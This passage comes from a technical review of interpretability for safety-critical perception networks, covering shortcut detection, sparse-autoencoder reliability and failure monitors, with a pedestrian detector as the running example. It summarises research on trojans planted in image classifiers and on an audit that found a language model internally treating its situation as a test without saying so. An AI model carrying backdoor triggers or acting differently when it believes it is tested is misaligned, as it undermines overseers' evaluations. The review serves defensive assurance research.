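Both driving studies used recorded data, so a bad decision by the model could not change what the camera showed next. Neither study could therefore test whether a suspicious feature would cause a crash. Both also examined planners, in which a feature near the output mixes information about the scene with information about the planned action.

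### Planting flaws and looking for them

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real network, so nobody can count how many an analysis missed. Researchers instead plant flaws and check whether people can find them.

In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs. In some training sets, they marked the images of one class with a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They counted a network as flawed if adding the mark to other images switched its answer to that class more than 85% of the time.

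The methods tried were saliency maps, a ranking of the most influential training images, and concept activation. For concept activation, the user supplies examples of a concept, such as stripes, and the method uses internal activations to measure how much the network's answer depends on that concept. It can only test concepts that the user has thought of.

Saliency maps highlighted the tag in both the flawed networks and the sound ones that ignored it. Adebayo and colleagues scored each map by its similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag, where 1 is a perfect match. For the dog photographs, the average score across the four kinds of map was 0.79 in the flawed networks and 0.77 in the sound ones.

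Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how strongly they would recommend each network, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among participants who had no warning about shortcuts, the median rating for a flawed network was 4 with no explanation and 3 with any of the explanations, so the explanations created some doubt but didn't lead people to reject the network. Among those warned about possible shortcuts, only participants using concept activation rejected the flawed network, with a median rating of 2.

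*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes part of this. It proposes a different way to measure whether explanations differ between flawed and sound networks, and argues that some explanation methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. However, a developer rarely has a sound copy of the network for comparison.

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 trojans, hidden rules that link a trigger to a wrong answer, in a network that classifies photographs. One made the network likely to label any photograph containing a fork as a cicada. The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so a normal test would not have exposed the trojans.

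Casper and colleagues then used nine methods that generate or select images to provoke a particular answer from the network, hoping the images would reveal the trigger. They split 1,000 people into groups, showed each group the images from one method or from all nine, and asked people to pick the trigger from eight options. Guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. No single method helped people identify the triggers more than half the time, and none worked for triggers that changed the style of a whole image, such as by giving it a wood-grain texture.

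Images generated from the network's inner neurons were less useful than those generated from its output. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through patterns across many neurons, and that many of the neurons they examined had little to do with the trigger. Sparse autoencoders are meant to solve that problem, but neither experiment tried one, so the results don't show what newer tools could do. But the tasks were also easier than real discovery, because an engineer examining a new detector has no list of eight options to choose from, and networks tend to learn planted triggers unusually strongly.

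### An agent that needs no access to the network's internals

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) replaced the human investigator with a language model. The agent proposes an explanation, such as "the detector prefers teddy bears in classrooms", then generates or edits images to test it. If the detector's scores don't match the prediction, the agent revises the explanation and tests again. In the teddy-bear example, it found that the detector actually responded to a child playing with the bear. Most investigations took two to four rounds.

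The agent was tested on 130 models built to rely on particular visual cues, of 18 types, and it did better when it could revise its explanations. It also reported that a YOLOv8 detector trained for autonomous driving relies on crosswalks to find pedestrians. Such a detector could miss people who cross elsewhere, and SMIRK's detector comes from the same family of networks. Elaine Herzberg was crossing away from a crosswalk when an Uber test vehicle killed her in Tempe, although Uber's system failed in a different way.

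Li and colleagues say that nobody had reported this reliance before, which makes it the best example of discovery in a driving detector among these studies. The agent found it by changing images and reading scores, without looking at any activations. Engineers would still need to test the detector with real people on real roads, because the agent relied partly on generated pictures.

We can't use this benchmark to judge whether an internal method would have done better. In each model with a planted flaw, a separate program checks for the chosen attribute and lowers the detector's score when the attribute is missing. The flaw is therefore outside the detector's weights, and analysing the detector's activations would not reveal it. A fair comparison would need flaws that the network learned during training.

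An agent can test only cases that it can propose and an image generator can draw. But the agent that Li and colleagues used ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, and newer models can probably search much more widely. Newer models would also help internal analysis, because language models can label features. Internal analysis will have to be compared with automated testing of this kind, which is harder to outperform than a fixed set of test images.

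### Chest drains in X-rays

Medicine has some of the best-documented shortcuts. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung with air trapped outside it, and doctors often treat it with a tube called a chest drain. Many X-rays labelled "pneumothorax" therefore show a drain already in place, so a network can get the right answer by detecting the tube.

*Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) describes how Oakden-Rayner and colleagues measured the effect of chest drains on a network trained on a large public collection of X-rays. The network had an AUROC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. This means it ranked a sick patient below a healthy one in roughly 6% of pairs with drains and 23% of pairs without. The patients without drains matter most because many of them have not yet been diagnosed.

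Oakden-Rayner and colleagues exposed the problem by comparing the network's results for patients with and without drains. Somebody had to suspect that drains affected the results and identify which images contained one, but the comparison did not require the network's activations. The ordinary test score had hidden the weakness because it combined both groups.

Internal methods can pick up the same kind of cue. In *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026), researchers asked a model to separate normal from abnormal chest X-rays and ranked the concepts it used. One of the top concepts was "wiring". The images that activated it most showed pacemaker wires and heart monitor leads, signs that a doctor was already worried about the patient. The researchers hadn't mentioned wires in the question, so this comes close to unprompted discovery. But by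 2026 medical devices were a well-known shortcut, so researchers who saw wires in a list of concepts would know at once what they meant.

*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies sparse autoencoders to the drain problem. In its training data, every patient with a pneumothorax has a drain. For each feature, an AI model examines the X-rays that activate it most, with the active region highlighted, and decides whether that region shows a spurious cue. This could save a radiologist from reviewing thousands of features. However, the model's instructions mention the drains and list tubes, wires and image borders as examples of spurious cues. A correct answer therefore shows that features can help confirm a suspected shortcut, but is much weaker evidence that they can help find an unfamiliar one.

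Looking at the images that most strongly activate a feature won't reveal what it represents if it responds to something people can't see, even if the reviewer is an expert. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reviews networks that used the hospital where an X-ray was taken or the manufacturer of an MRI scanner. It also cites a study in which networks could predict a patient's race from medical images although experts could not see how. Comparing error rates between hospitals or groups of patients can still show that something is wrong.

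An analyst also has to look in the right layer. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, in earlier experiments a planted shortcut made of faint noise across the whole image appeared in a network's early layers, while a small red square appeared in later ones. An autoencoder attached to a single layer could miss one of the shortcuts.

### Explaining a false alarm

Internal analysis has a clearer advantage in working out the cause of a suspected flaw, which can be part of confirming it. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, studied two vision-language models meant to warn when a construction worker stood dangerously close to an excavator. Testing had already shown that such models raise too many false alarms. The models might fail to detect the worker, fail to encode the distance, or encode the distance but not use it, and each cause would need a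 different repair.

Zhou made 355 pairs of images in which the same worker stood either near the excavator or far from it. Of the two models tested, Qwen wrongly reported a hazard in 74% of the far scenes and InternVL in all of them. Yet both models' activations contained information about distance, since a simple classifier trained on them could tell near from far, with an AUROC of 0.82 for Qwen and 0.91 for InternVL. The worker's presence affected the models' answers more than distance did. Moving the worker close to the excavator raised Qwen's hazard score by less than half as much as adding the worker to the scene did.

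Part of this finding came from ordinary testing. When Zhou removed the worker from the picture, Qwen's rate of hazard warnings fell to 11%, which already suggested that the worker's presence was the cause. The activations added evidence that improving the model's visual perception would probably not fix the problem.

Zhou tried to remove the bias by changing attention components, individual neurons and directions in the activations, but none of these changes removed it. Using the distance information directly worked better, raising the share of safe scenes that Qwen classified correctly from 36% to 58% at the same rate of detected hazards. However, workers would soon ignore a monitor that raises an alarm in 42% of safe scenes.

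### Warnings from a robot's activations

Predicting failures during operation is easier to study than discovering hazards that testing missed, because researchers can record many attempts and count how often a warning was right. The best recent experiments use robot arms controlled by vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements.

Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026), in *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, recorded a robot's 500 simulated attempts at ten household tasks, such as putting two coffee pots on a stove. The robot succeeded 52% of the time. They trained one set of predictors on the model's raw activations and another on sparse-autoencoder features to predict failure. On held-out attempts, the AUROC was 0.80 for the raw activations and 0.81 for the features.

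A warning is useful only if the robot can still recover. Rogers and colleagues therefore restored saved simulator states, ran the robot several times from each one, and estimated the point after which its chance of success stayed at or below 10%. Before that point, the features had an AUROC of 0.71 (95% interval 0.62–0.79) and the raw activations 0.65 (0.57–0.74). The intervals overlap so much that the difference could easily be chance. This table shows how the feature-based monitor performed at three alarm thresholds.

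| Threshold | Successful attempts with a false alarm | Failures flagged in time | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps |

These figures come from a robot that fails about half the time. If a system failed once in 10,000 attempts and the monitor's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, even the strictest threshold would produce about 4,200 false alarms for every failure flagged in time. A car's perception system would need a monitor with a far lower false-alarm rate.

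In *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*, Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) built a monitor using only features they could name. A feature gets a name such as "gripper near the bowl" only if that description is true at least 90% of the time when the feature is active, and the name must pass the same check on new attempts. If the feature for closing the gripper becomes active while the one for being near the bowl stays off, the monitor can report that the robot decided to close its gripper too early.

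Ahmed and colleagues compared this monitor with one that used all the activations. The figures are AUROCs, with the share of successful attempts that triggered a false alarm in brackets.

| Model and task | All activations | Named features |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, spatial tasks | 1.00 (2%) | 1.00 (3%) |
| OpenVLA, object tasks | 0.91 (7%) | 0.89 (5%) |
| OpenVLA, goal tasks | 0.92 (7%) | 0.92 (5%) |
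| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.60 (4%) | 0.58 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.63 (3%) | 0.72 (2%) |
| π0.5, simulated | 0.988 (6%) | 0.991 (3%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stove | 0.74 (13%) | 0.70 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, cups | 0.61 (13%) | 0.60 (0%) |

The two monitors detect failures about equally well, and the one using named features often raises fewer false alarms. On the real robot, neither monitor was distinguishable from chance. Ahmed and colleagues attribute this to their recordings, in which an operator stopped each failing attempt after about two seconds. A variant they had chosen in advance did better, catching 8 of 11 failures on the stove task with one false alarm.

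Most of these warnings came after the failure had begun. In the simulated π0.5 tasks, warnings based on the named features came a median of 10 steps after the failure started, compared with 25 for warnings based on all activations. A late warning could still help a slow robot arm, but it may be too late for a car, which travels almost 20 metres in a second at 70 km/h.

The named features were less successful at explaining failures. A language model diagnosing failures from the monitor's record identified the right type in 15 of 48 OpenVLA cases. A simple rule using the same record did about as well.

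Both monitors also had to learn from examples of failure. In the cup-stacking task, the improved variant caught every attempt that failed on the second cup and none that failed on the first, because those attempts ended before the robot reached any state the monitor had learned to recognise. A pedestrian detector's monitor would have the same difficulty with people in pale coats if its training examples included no earlier misses of that kind.

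### Which task the evidence supports

The evidence for internal analysis is strongest when it is used to confirm and explain a suspected flaw. It is most useful for this when several causes would produce the same error, as with the excavator warnings, or when the right test images are hard to obtain. If an engineer can photograph a few hundred people in pale coats, testing the detector on those photographs gives better evidence, because it directly measures how often the detector fails.

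Activations clearly contain information that helps predict failures. The case for interpreting them is weaker, because monitors that use activations without interpreting them work about as well, and an assessor can judge either kind of monitor by its record of correct and false alarms.

Looking inside a network has not yet been shown to find hazards that testing missed. The most promising lead from inside a driving model is that a car ahead influences GTRS's traffic-light score, but no test has connected this influence to dangerous driving. The runway study has a similar gap, because nobody has tried its method on a network known to rely on a shortcut. The lack of proof isn't strong evidence that discovery is impossible, because researchers have only just begun to apply sparse autoencoders to driving models, and companies that find flaws in their own networks have little reason to publish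 them.

A direct contest would be more informative than more examples. Researchers could train several pedestrian detectors on data with different hidden shortcuts and give them to two teams with equal time and computing power. One team could work only with images and outputs, but could use an agent like the one that found the reliance on crosswalks. The other team could also examine activations. Neither team would receive a list of possible flaws, and a flaw would count only if it made the detector miss people in new images. If the second team consistently found more flaws, developers would have a good reason to look inside a detector before releasing a car that uses it.

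## Are the explanations true to the network, complete and stable?

If an analysis of a network suggests a flaw, engineers can test the detector on new images, and a false lead wastes only some of their time. Relying on a favourable finding is riskier. Suppose a developer argues that its pedestrian detector recognises people by their legs and heads, and supports this with a list of features. An assessor who accepts the argument relies on that list in situations nobody has tested. The network must therefore actually use the listed features, and the list must include every cue that matters. A second analyst should arrive at much the same list, and a reader should be able to use it to predict how the network will respond to a new image.

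### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) tested whether explanations were faithful by replacing the trained weights of image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer, and redrawing the saliency maps. This destroyed what the networks had learned, so a faithful map should have changed completely. Some methods passed, but the maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method at the time, hardly changed because they mostly traced edges in the photograph. An assessor could easily mistake a crisp outline of a pedestrian for evidence that the network had recognised one.

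Feature visualisation, another early method, generates an image that activates a chosen neuron as strongly as possible. Robert Geirhos and colleagues showed in *Don't Trust Your Eyes* (2023) that a developer can manipulate the result. They built networks in which the visualisation shows an arbitrary picture while the neuron behaves normally on ordinary photographs. They also found that unmanipulated networks process the generated images very differently from photographs, so the images can mislead even if nobody has tampered with the network.

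Sparse autoencoders have similar problems. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied the random-weights test to them in language models. To score a feature, one language model usually describes it from examples of text that activate it, and a second model uses the description to predict where else the feature will be active. Features from networks with random weights scored surprisingly close to features from trained networks.

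One possible explanation is that the input already has structure that even a random network largely preserves. For example, grass and tarmac have different pixel values, and they will usually still differ after a series of random sums. An autoencoder could then find a "grass" feature in an untrained network. Finding a feature with a clear meaning therefore doesn't prove that the network learned it during training.

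Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. In some of their baselines the feature directions were random, and in others the pattern of activations was. These baselines nearly matched fully trained autoencoders on three standard measures, which researchers mostly use on language models:

| Measure | Random baselines | Trained autoencoders |
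|---|---|---|
| How well descriptions fit the features | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Identifying a concept from a few features | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing the model's behaviour by editing features | 0.73 | 0.72 |

This means that a developer can't use good scores on these measures to show that the trained features are right, though it doesn't prove that they are wrong.

The last row is the most worrying for certification, because editing features is close to ablation, which is supposed to be the stronger kind of evidence. If subtracting a direction from the activations makes a pedestrian's box disappear, the detection depended on something along that direction. But subtracting any of many other directions might do the same, so the result doesn't show that the network has a "leg feature". A developer should at least report the effect of subtracting random directions at the same strength. The attempt to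 repair the GTRS driving model also lacked this control.

### What the missing one per cent can hide

The claim that a detector doesn't rely on clothing is a claim about everything the network computes, so an incomplete list of features can't establish it. Researchers usually measure completeness by the share of variance a dictionary explains:

explained variance = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction / average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

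This is an average over all patches of all images, so a rare feature barely affects it. In an invented example, the squared distance averages 100 per patch, and a dictionary reconstructs ordinary patches with a squared error of 1. The network also has a wheelchair feature that the dictionary lacks. The feature is active on one patch in 10,000, with a strength of 10. It points in a direction of its own, so it adds 10² = 100 to the squared distance on those patches.

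| | Ordinary patch | Patch with a wheelchair |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance from the mean | 100 | 200 |
| Squared error | 1 | 101 |
| Share unexplained | 1% | about 50% |

The dictionary explains 98.99% of the variance over all patches. Without the wheelchair feature, it misses half of what the network represents on the patches where a wheelchair appears, yet adding that feature would raise the overall figure only to 99.00%. The unexplained 1% could contain about a hundred such features. Training also discourages such features, because an autoencoder has a limited number of them, and using one to describe asphalt slightly better lowers the average error more than using it for wheelchairs, as long as the improvement exceeds 0.01% of the total variance.

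Engineers can partly guard against this by looking at the worst errors instead of the average. In the example, the error on a wheelchair patch is about a hundred times the usual error, so a list of the worst-explained patches would point engineers to wheelchairs even if nobody had thought to check them. This works only if the recorded images include some wheelchairs.

A dictionary can reproduce the activations with the wrong features, so a small reconstruction error doesn't prove completeness either. In the earlier two-neuron example, a wheel and a road marking together gave exactly the same activations as a leg. Korznikov and colleagues used synthetic activations built from known features to measure what share of the true features dictionaries recover. Three of the four leading types of autoencoder explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

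Another check is to replace the activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and measure how well the network still works. Lucius Bushnaq estimated the loss in performance for language models in a 2024 comment on the forum LessWrong (*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*). Inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time at a single layer typically left a model predicting text only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq added that most papers reported the loss on a scale that made it look small. The equivalent for a pedestrian detector would be to count the people it misses with and without the autoencoder, with separate counts for wheelchair users, children and other groups that are rare in the data.

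### Features that stay off when they should be on

A dictionary can be unreliable even if it contains the right feature, because that feature may respond to only some of the relevant inputs. Analysts name a feature from examples that activate it, and they can't tell from those examples which relevant inputs it misses.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the sensitivity of features in a language model, Gemma 2 2B. They gave another language model 15 texts that activated a feature and had it write ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 features with clear meanings, 82 responded to half or fewer of the new texts, and 23 to a fifth or fewer. To check that the new texts were fair tests, human raters compared 62 texts that had failed to activate a feature with the original examples.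 The raters judged 79% indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for new texts that did activate the feature.

About 6% of the clear features were unreliable, but this figure excludes 79% of the features Tian and colleagues sampled. They dropped features that had too few examples to test or that failed to respond to shortened versions of their own examples. The dropped features included the rare ones, which are often the most important for safety. Larger dictionaries also had lower average sensitivity, so adding features to make a dictionary more complete can make its features less dependable on average.

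One known cause is absorption, in which a specific feature takes over from a general one. An autoencoder activates one fewer feature by switching off "maths" whenever "algebra" is active, because the algebra feature can carry both meanings. Similarly, a pedestrian detector's general feature for people might be off for children because a separate feature covers them. An engineer who ablated the general feature would then underestimate how much the detector depends on recognising people. A monitor that required the general feature to be active could raise a false alarm at every child.

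### Two runs, two dictionaries

An autoencoder starts training from random weights. If a second run with different random weights gives a different dictionary for the same network, part of what an assessor reads in a safety case depends on chance.

In *Archetypal SAE*, Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025) measured the difference for vision networks. They trained the same autoencoder four times on the same data with different random numbers, paired the features from different runs as closely as possible, and averaged the cosine similarity of the pairs. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The average was around 0.5 for DINOv2, the general-purpose vision network that the runway study built on. Fel and colleagues interpret this as roughly half of the features reappearing and the other half being new. It could also mean that every feature had turned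 by 60 degrees, and the truth is probably somewhere in between. The second most important feature for recognising a rabbit in one run had no close counterpart in another. Changing 5% or 10% of the training data had a similar effect to changing the random numbers.

Results for language models vary a lot. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature dictionary for Llama 3 8B were shared across runs. It recommends treating a dictionary as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a full list of what the model uses. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports that, across 96 smaller dictionaries trained on GPT-2, a feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs on average, though most features reappeared either nearly every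 time or almost never.

Gerasimov and colleagues also report some reassuring results. The unstable features mattered less to the model's predictions. Removing four times as many of them did less damage than removing stable ones. Together, the unstable features covered much the same region of the activation space in every run, which suggests that the runs captured the same information but split it into different features. Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable dictionaries, without losing explained variance, by pooling features from many runs and keeping the most frequent.

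A certifier should be careful with the first of these results. The unstable features were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and a rarely active feature has little effect on average even if it matters greatly when active. A wheelchair feature could easily be unstable because it is rarely active, and a method that keeps only the features that recur most often might discard it.

Fel and colleagues proposed the archetypal sparse autoencoder to reduce instability. It restricts each feature direction to a weighted average of real activations, which keeps the directions close to the data. They reported much more stable dictionaries, and a slightly relaxed version reconstructed the activations as well as ordinary autoencoders did.

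Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Ablating Archetypes*, found that the archetypal runs were stable because they had all started from the same dictionary, made by clustering the activations and taking the centre of each cluster. The ordinary runs had started from random directions. To separate the effect of the starting dictionary from that of the archetypal method, they used an example published by Fel and colleagues, with DINOv2 activations from pictures of rabbits. The distance in the table is 1 minus the average cosine similarity, so a lower number means that two runs agree better.

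| Autoencoder | Starting dictionary | Distance between two runs | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Random | 0.433 | 57.3% |
| Archetypal | Cluster centres | 0.243 | 54.2% |
| Ordinary | Cluster centres | 0.068 | 57.0% |

The ordinary autoencoder was by far the most stable when both of its runs started from the same point, so the archetypal restriction reduced stability here rather than causing it. In a small language model, Brzozowski and Chung also started the archetypal runs from different points. After the same amount of training, those runs were still 0.35 apart, compared with 0.17 for ordinary runs. They tested only one class of image, one layer of one language model and one group of settings, so the restriction may help elsewhere.

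If two runs start from the same dictionary and end close together, the analysis is repeatable. This is only weak evidence that the features are real, because the shared starting point made a different result unlikely. Runs that start far apart and converge are much better evidence, because only the data could have brought them together.

### Comparing one software release with the next

Manufacturers update the software in cars over the air, so an analysis of one release soon describes a network that is no longer in use. Suppose engineers find the dark-cloth feature, retrain the detector with more pictures of pale coats, analyse the new release and no longer find the feature. If a quarter of features fail to reappear even when the network stays the same, as in the GPT-2 experiment, the missing feature is only weak evidence that retraining removed it.

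The engineers could train ten dictionaries on each release. If the feature appeared in all ten for the old release and in none for the new one, the network would almost certainly have changed. Starting every dictionary from the same point might reduce the noise, but only if the two releases arrange their activations similarly. Retraining from scratch can rearrange them completely.

Even convincing evidence that the feature had disappeared wouldn't show that the detector now finds people in pale coats, because the detector could rely on the same cue through other features. The engineers would still have to test every update on photographs of people in pale coats.

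### Can a reader predict what a feature will do?

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. An assessor needs such predictions for situations the tests don't cover, and researchers can measure how well people make them.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) adapts the scoring method for language models to images. One AI model describes each of 16 squares of an image in words. A language model receives these descriptions for five images, along with the feature's activity in each square, and infers what the feature responds to. It then predicts the feature's activity in ten other images, five that activate the feature strongly and five chosen at random. The score is the correlation between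 predicted and actual activity.

Chiaburu and colleagues tried 27 combinations of autoencoder, vision network and image collection. All of them explained between 89% and 99% of the variance, but their average scores were only 0.02 to 0.43. A correlation of 0.43 means that the predictions account for about 19% of the variation in a feature's activity. Other common measures of a good dictionary didn't agree with this score, and most didn't agree with one another, so a developer could probably find one that makes its dictionary look good. The scores may be too low because a written description loses visual detail, and Chiaburu and colleagues say it isn't clear how much of the low score is due to the features themselves.

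They also gave a similar task to people, who looked at the images themselves. Participants' predictions had an average correlation with the real values of 0.51 for a feature that responds to branches and 0.63 for one that responds to water. The feature was completely inactive in six of the 20 test images, and only 7 of the 16 participants recognised all or nearly all of these. The study covers only two features, both with everyday names. If readers often expect a "water" feature to be active when it isn't, an assessor could make the same mistake with a "pedestrian" feature and overestimate how much support the detector has for its answer.

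*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Roland Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) tested whether larger networks are easier to interpret, as they might be if they had enough neurons to give each concept its own. People saw images that activated a unit strongly or weakly, then chose which of two new images would activate it more. Across nine vision models, they did no better with larger models or with models trained on more data. None of the newer models was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, a network from 2014.

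Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire is much more optimistic. His essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, which he calls a working hypothesis, re-examines GoogLeNet, also known as InceptionV1. Early studies of this network found almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata retrained it with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and reports that 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are now easy to interpret. Versions across a 300-fold range of sizes were also broadly readable. Neurons were more specific in the larger versions, which had, for example, separate neurons for particular kinds of car instead of one for all cars.

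Cammarata agrees with Zimmermann and colleagues that size makes little difference, but blames the earlier difficulties on flawed architectures and weak tools instead of superposition. In similar work on language models, also from Goodfire, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) found that individual neurons do jobs that people can describe concisely and predict.

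If Cammarata is right, analysts could read a network's own neurons instead of a dictionary that changes from run to run. That would remove much of the stability problem for any one release, although retraining could still change the neurons. InceptionV1 classifies photographs, so someone still has to show that a pedestrian detector's neurons are readable too. Readable neurons also don't make a detector safe, since one of them may respond very clearly to dark cloth.

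### The case for partial tools

Many researchers now accept that they can't explain a whole network but argue that partial tools are still useful. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's interpretability team moved away from ambitious reverse engineering during 2025. The team now tries to solve practical safety problems directly and measures its progress with experiments.

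A tool can pass such an experiment without being complete or fully understood. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) used single neurons in language models to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a comparison lets a developer decide whether the neurons are worth using without settling whether neurons or dictionary features are the network's true units.

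*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to translate a language model's activations into ordinary text. The training rewards text from which another model can rebuild the activations, but doesn't explicitly reward true explanations. In an audit of the language model Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the translations still revealed cases in which the model internally represented its situation as a test but its output didn't mention this. The researchers checked these findings with other methods.

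*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) treats features in image networks as a source of hypotheses to test. A dictionary that misses most features and changes with every run can still be useful for this if it helps engineers find the dark-cloth problem once.

### How the field rates itself

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability are fairly open about these limits. Sharkey and colleagues wrote in January 2025 that the field still had "considerable distance to cover" before it made satisfactory progress on most of its goals. They also said that current methods for splitting a network into parts lack solid theoretical foundations.

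Nearly two years later, Barez and colleagues wrote in their survey that it was unclear whether current methods are suitable and sufficient for the crucial failures that testing handles badly. They list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using these methods. Both reviews cover neural networks in general, but much of the work they discuss is on language models, which are transformers. Barez and colleagues count transfer to other kinds of network as an open problem. SMIRK's detector and many others used in driving are convolutional networks, so results from language models may not carry over to them.

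Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, had one of the most ambitious interpretability programmes, but a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult to produce. On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the company's interpretability team had shifted away from trying to understand networks completely by breaking them into parts. The team now concentrates on work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

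One of Lindsey's main reasons for this change applies only to language models. Newer ones can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor that text may learn less from it. Lindsey thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and use monitors that inspect the activations directly. This reason doesn't apply to a pedestrian detector, which never writes out its reasoning. Lindsey's other main reason, the need to find out why a model misbehaved, also applies to cars. After a crash, investigators would have the camera images and the network, and could test an explanation of that failure without explaining everything else the network does.

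## How much weight can an internal finding carry in a safety argument?

Unlike a crash investigator, who can test an explanation against a known failure, an assessor has to judge failures before they happen, using a claim such as "the detector dangerously misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters". An internal finding, such as "the detector responds to legs and heads, and its boxes disappear without those features", doesn't give a failure rate even if it is true. A developer who wants to use the finding has to show which part of the safety case it supports and how much it should change the assessor's judgment.

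### One strand among several

Safety researchers at the University of York treat interpretability as one part of a safety case. Ward's *Interpretability requirements* calls interpretability "one way" to provide assurance that a system will be safe enough.

Ward and Habli (2020), in *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning*, turned this view into a pattern, a reusable part of a safety case with blanks for project details. According to *Ethical Assurance* (2021), the pattern's top claim is that a particular model is sufficiently interpretable in its intended context. The developer fills in the model, the kind of interpretability and the context, including the setting and audience. Either a simple model that people can read directly or a complex one with a separate method for explaining its outputs could satisfy the claim.

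The pattern starts with why the project needs interpretability, which determines what evidence to collect. Ward contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards, for legal reasons, with one in which accidents are unacceptable and engineers need to predict what the model will do. Engineers need such predictions for a pedestrian detector, and they are much harder to provide than an explanation of one past decision.

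A detector can satisfy the top claim and still be dangerous, because the claim is about interpretability. The developer therefore has to connect the explanation to a hazard. York's guidance on machine learning describes interpretability as a "soft constraint", which developers may treat as a safety requirement only if they clearly link it to a safety outcome.

That guidance is part of AMLAS, a method for building a safety case for a machine-learning component. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) describes its six stages, in which developers define the component's role in the vehicle, derive its safety requirements, collect data, train the model, verify it and install it. Each stage has its own argument pattern, and the completed patterns together form the safety case.

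AMLAS calls for at least performance and robustness requirements. Interpretability is one of several practical qualities, along with reusability, that developers may consider when they choose a model during training. They must show that those choices don't compromise safety.

The training stage nevertheless has a gap that internal evidence could fill. One of its claims is that the model's parameters are appropriate for meeting the safety requirements. The pattern's only evidence for this claim is the development log. In the worked example, a stop-sign detector, developers may start from a network trained for an autonomous truck because they believe the driving scenes have similar features. The log can record this belief, but it can't show what the network learned from the truck's data. For instance, truck cameras usually sit higher than car cameras, so an analysis of the network's features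 could look for signs that it might have learned to rely on stop signs appearing lower in the image.

Researchers outside the car industry also give internal evidence a limited role. *The Role of Explainability in Assuring Safety of Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2021) concludes that explanation methods are valuable in a safety case but not sufficient alone. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) list "mechanistic" evidence as one of seven types, alongside test results, formal methods and field data. They also write that the internal mechanisms of large networks are not interpretable in causal or mechanistic terms, so listing this evidence does not amount to endorsing current tools.

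The chance that the car fails is different from the chance that the safety argument is wrong. A claim of one miss in 10,000 might be almost certainly right, or it might depend on a guess about the test data. *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025) analyses what causes uncertainty in arguments about autonomous systems and identifies several extensions to conventional methods that, combined, may partly close the gap with ordinary safety-critical systems. Internal evidence mostly affects uncertainty about the argument, since finding a leg feature doesn't make the detector any better at finding people.

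### An argument for a pedestrian detector

This fragment of a safety case is for an imaginary detector, with the same limit and number of encounters as in the SOTIF example.

- Claim: in its operational design domain, the detector dangerously misses at most one pedestrian in 10,000 encounters.
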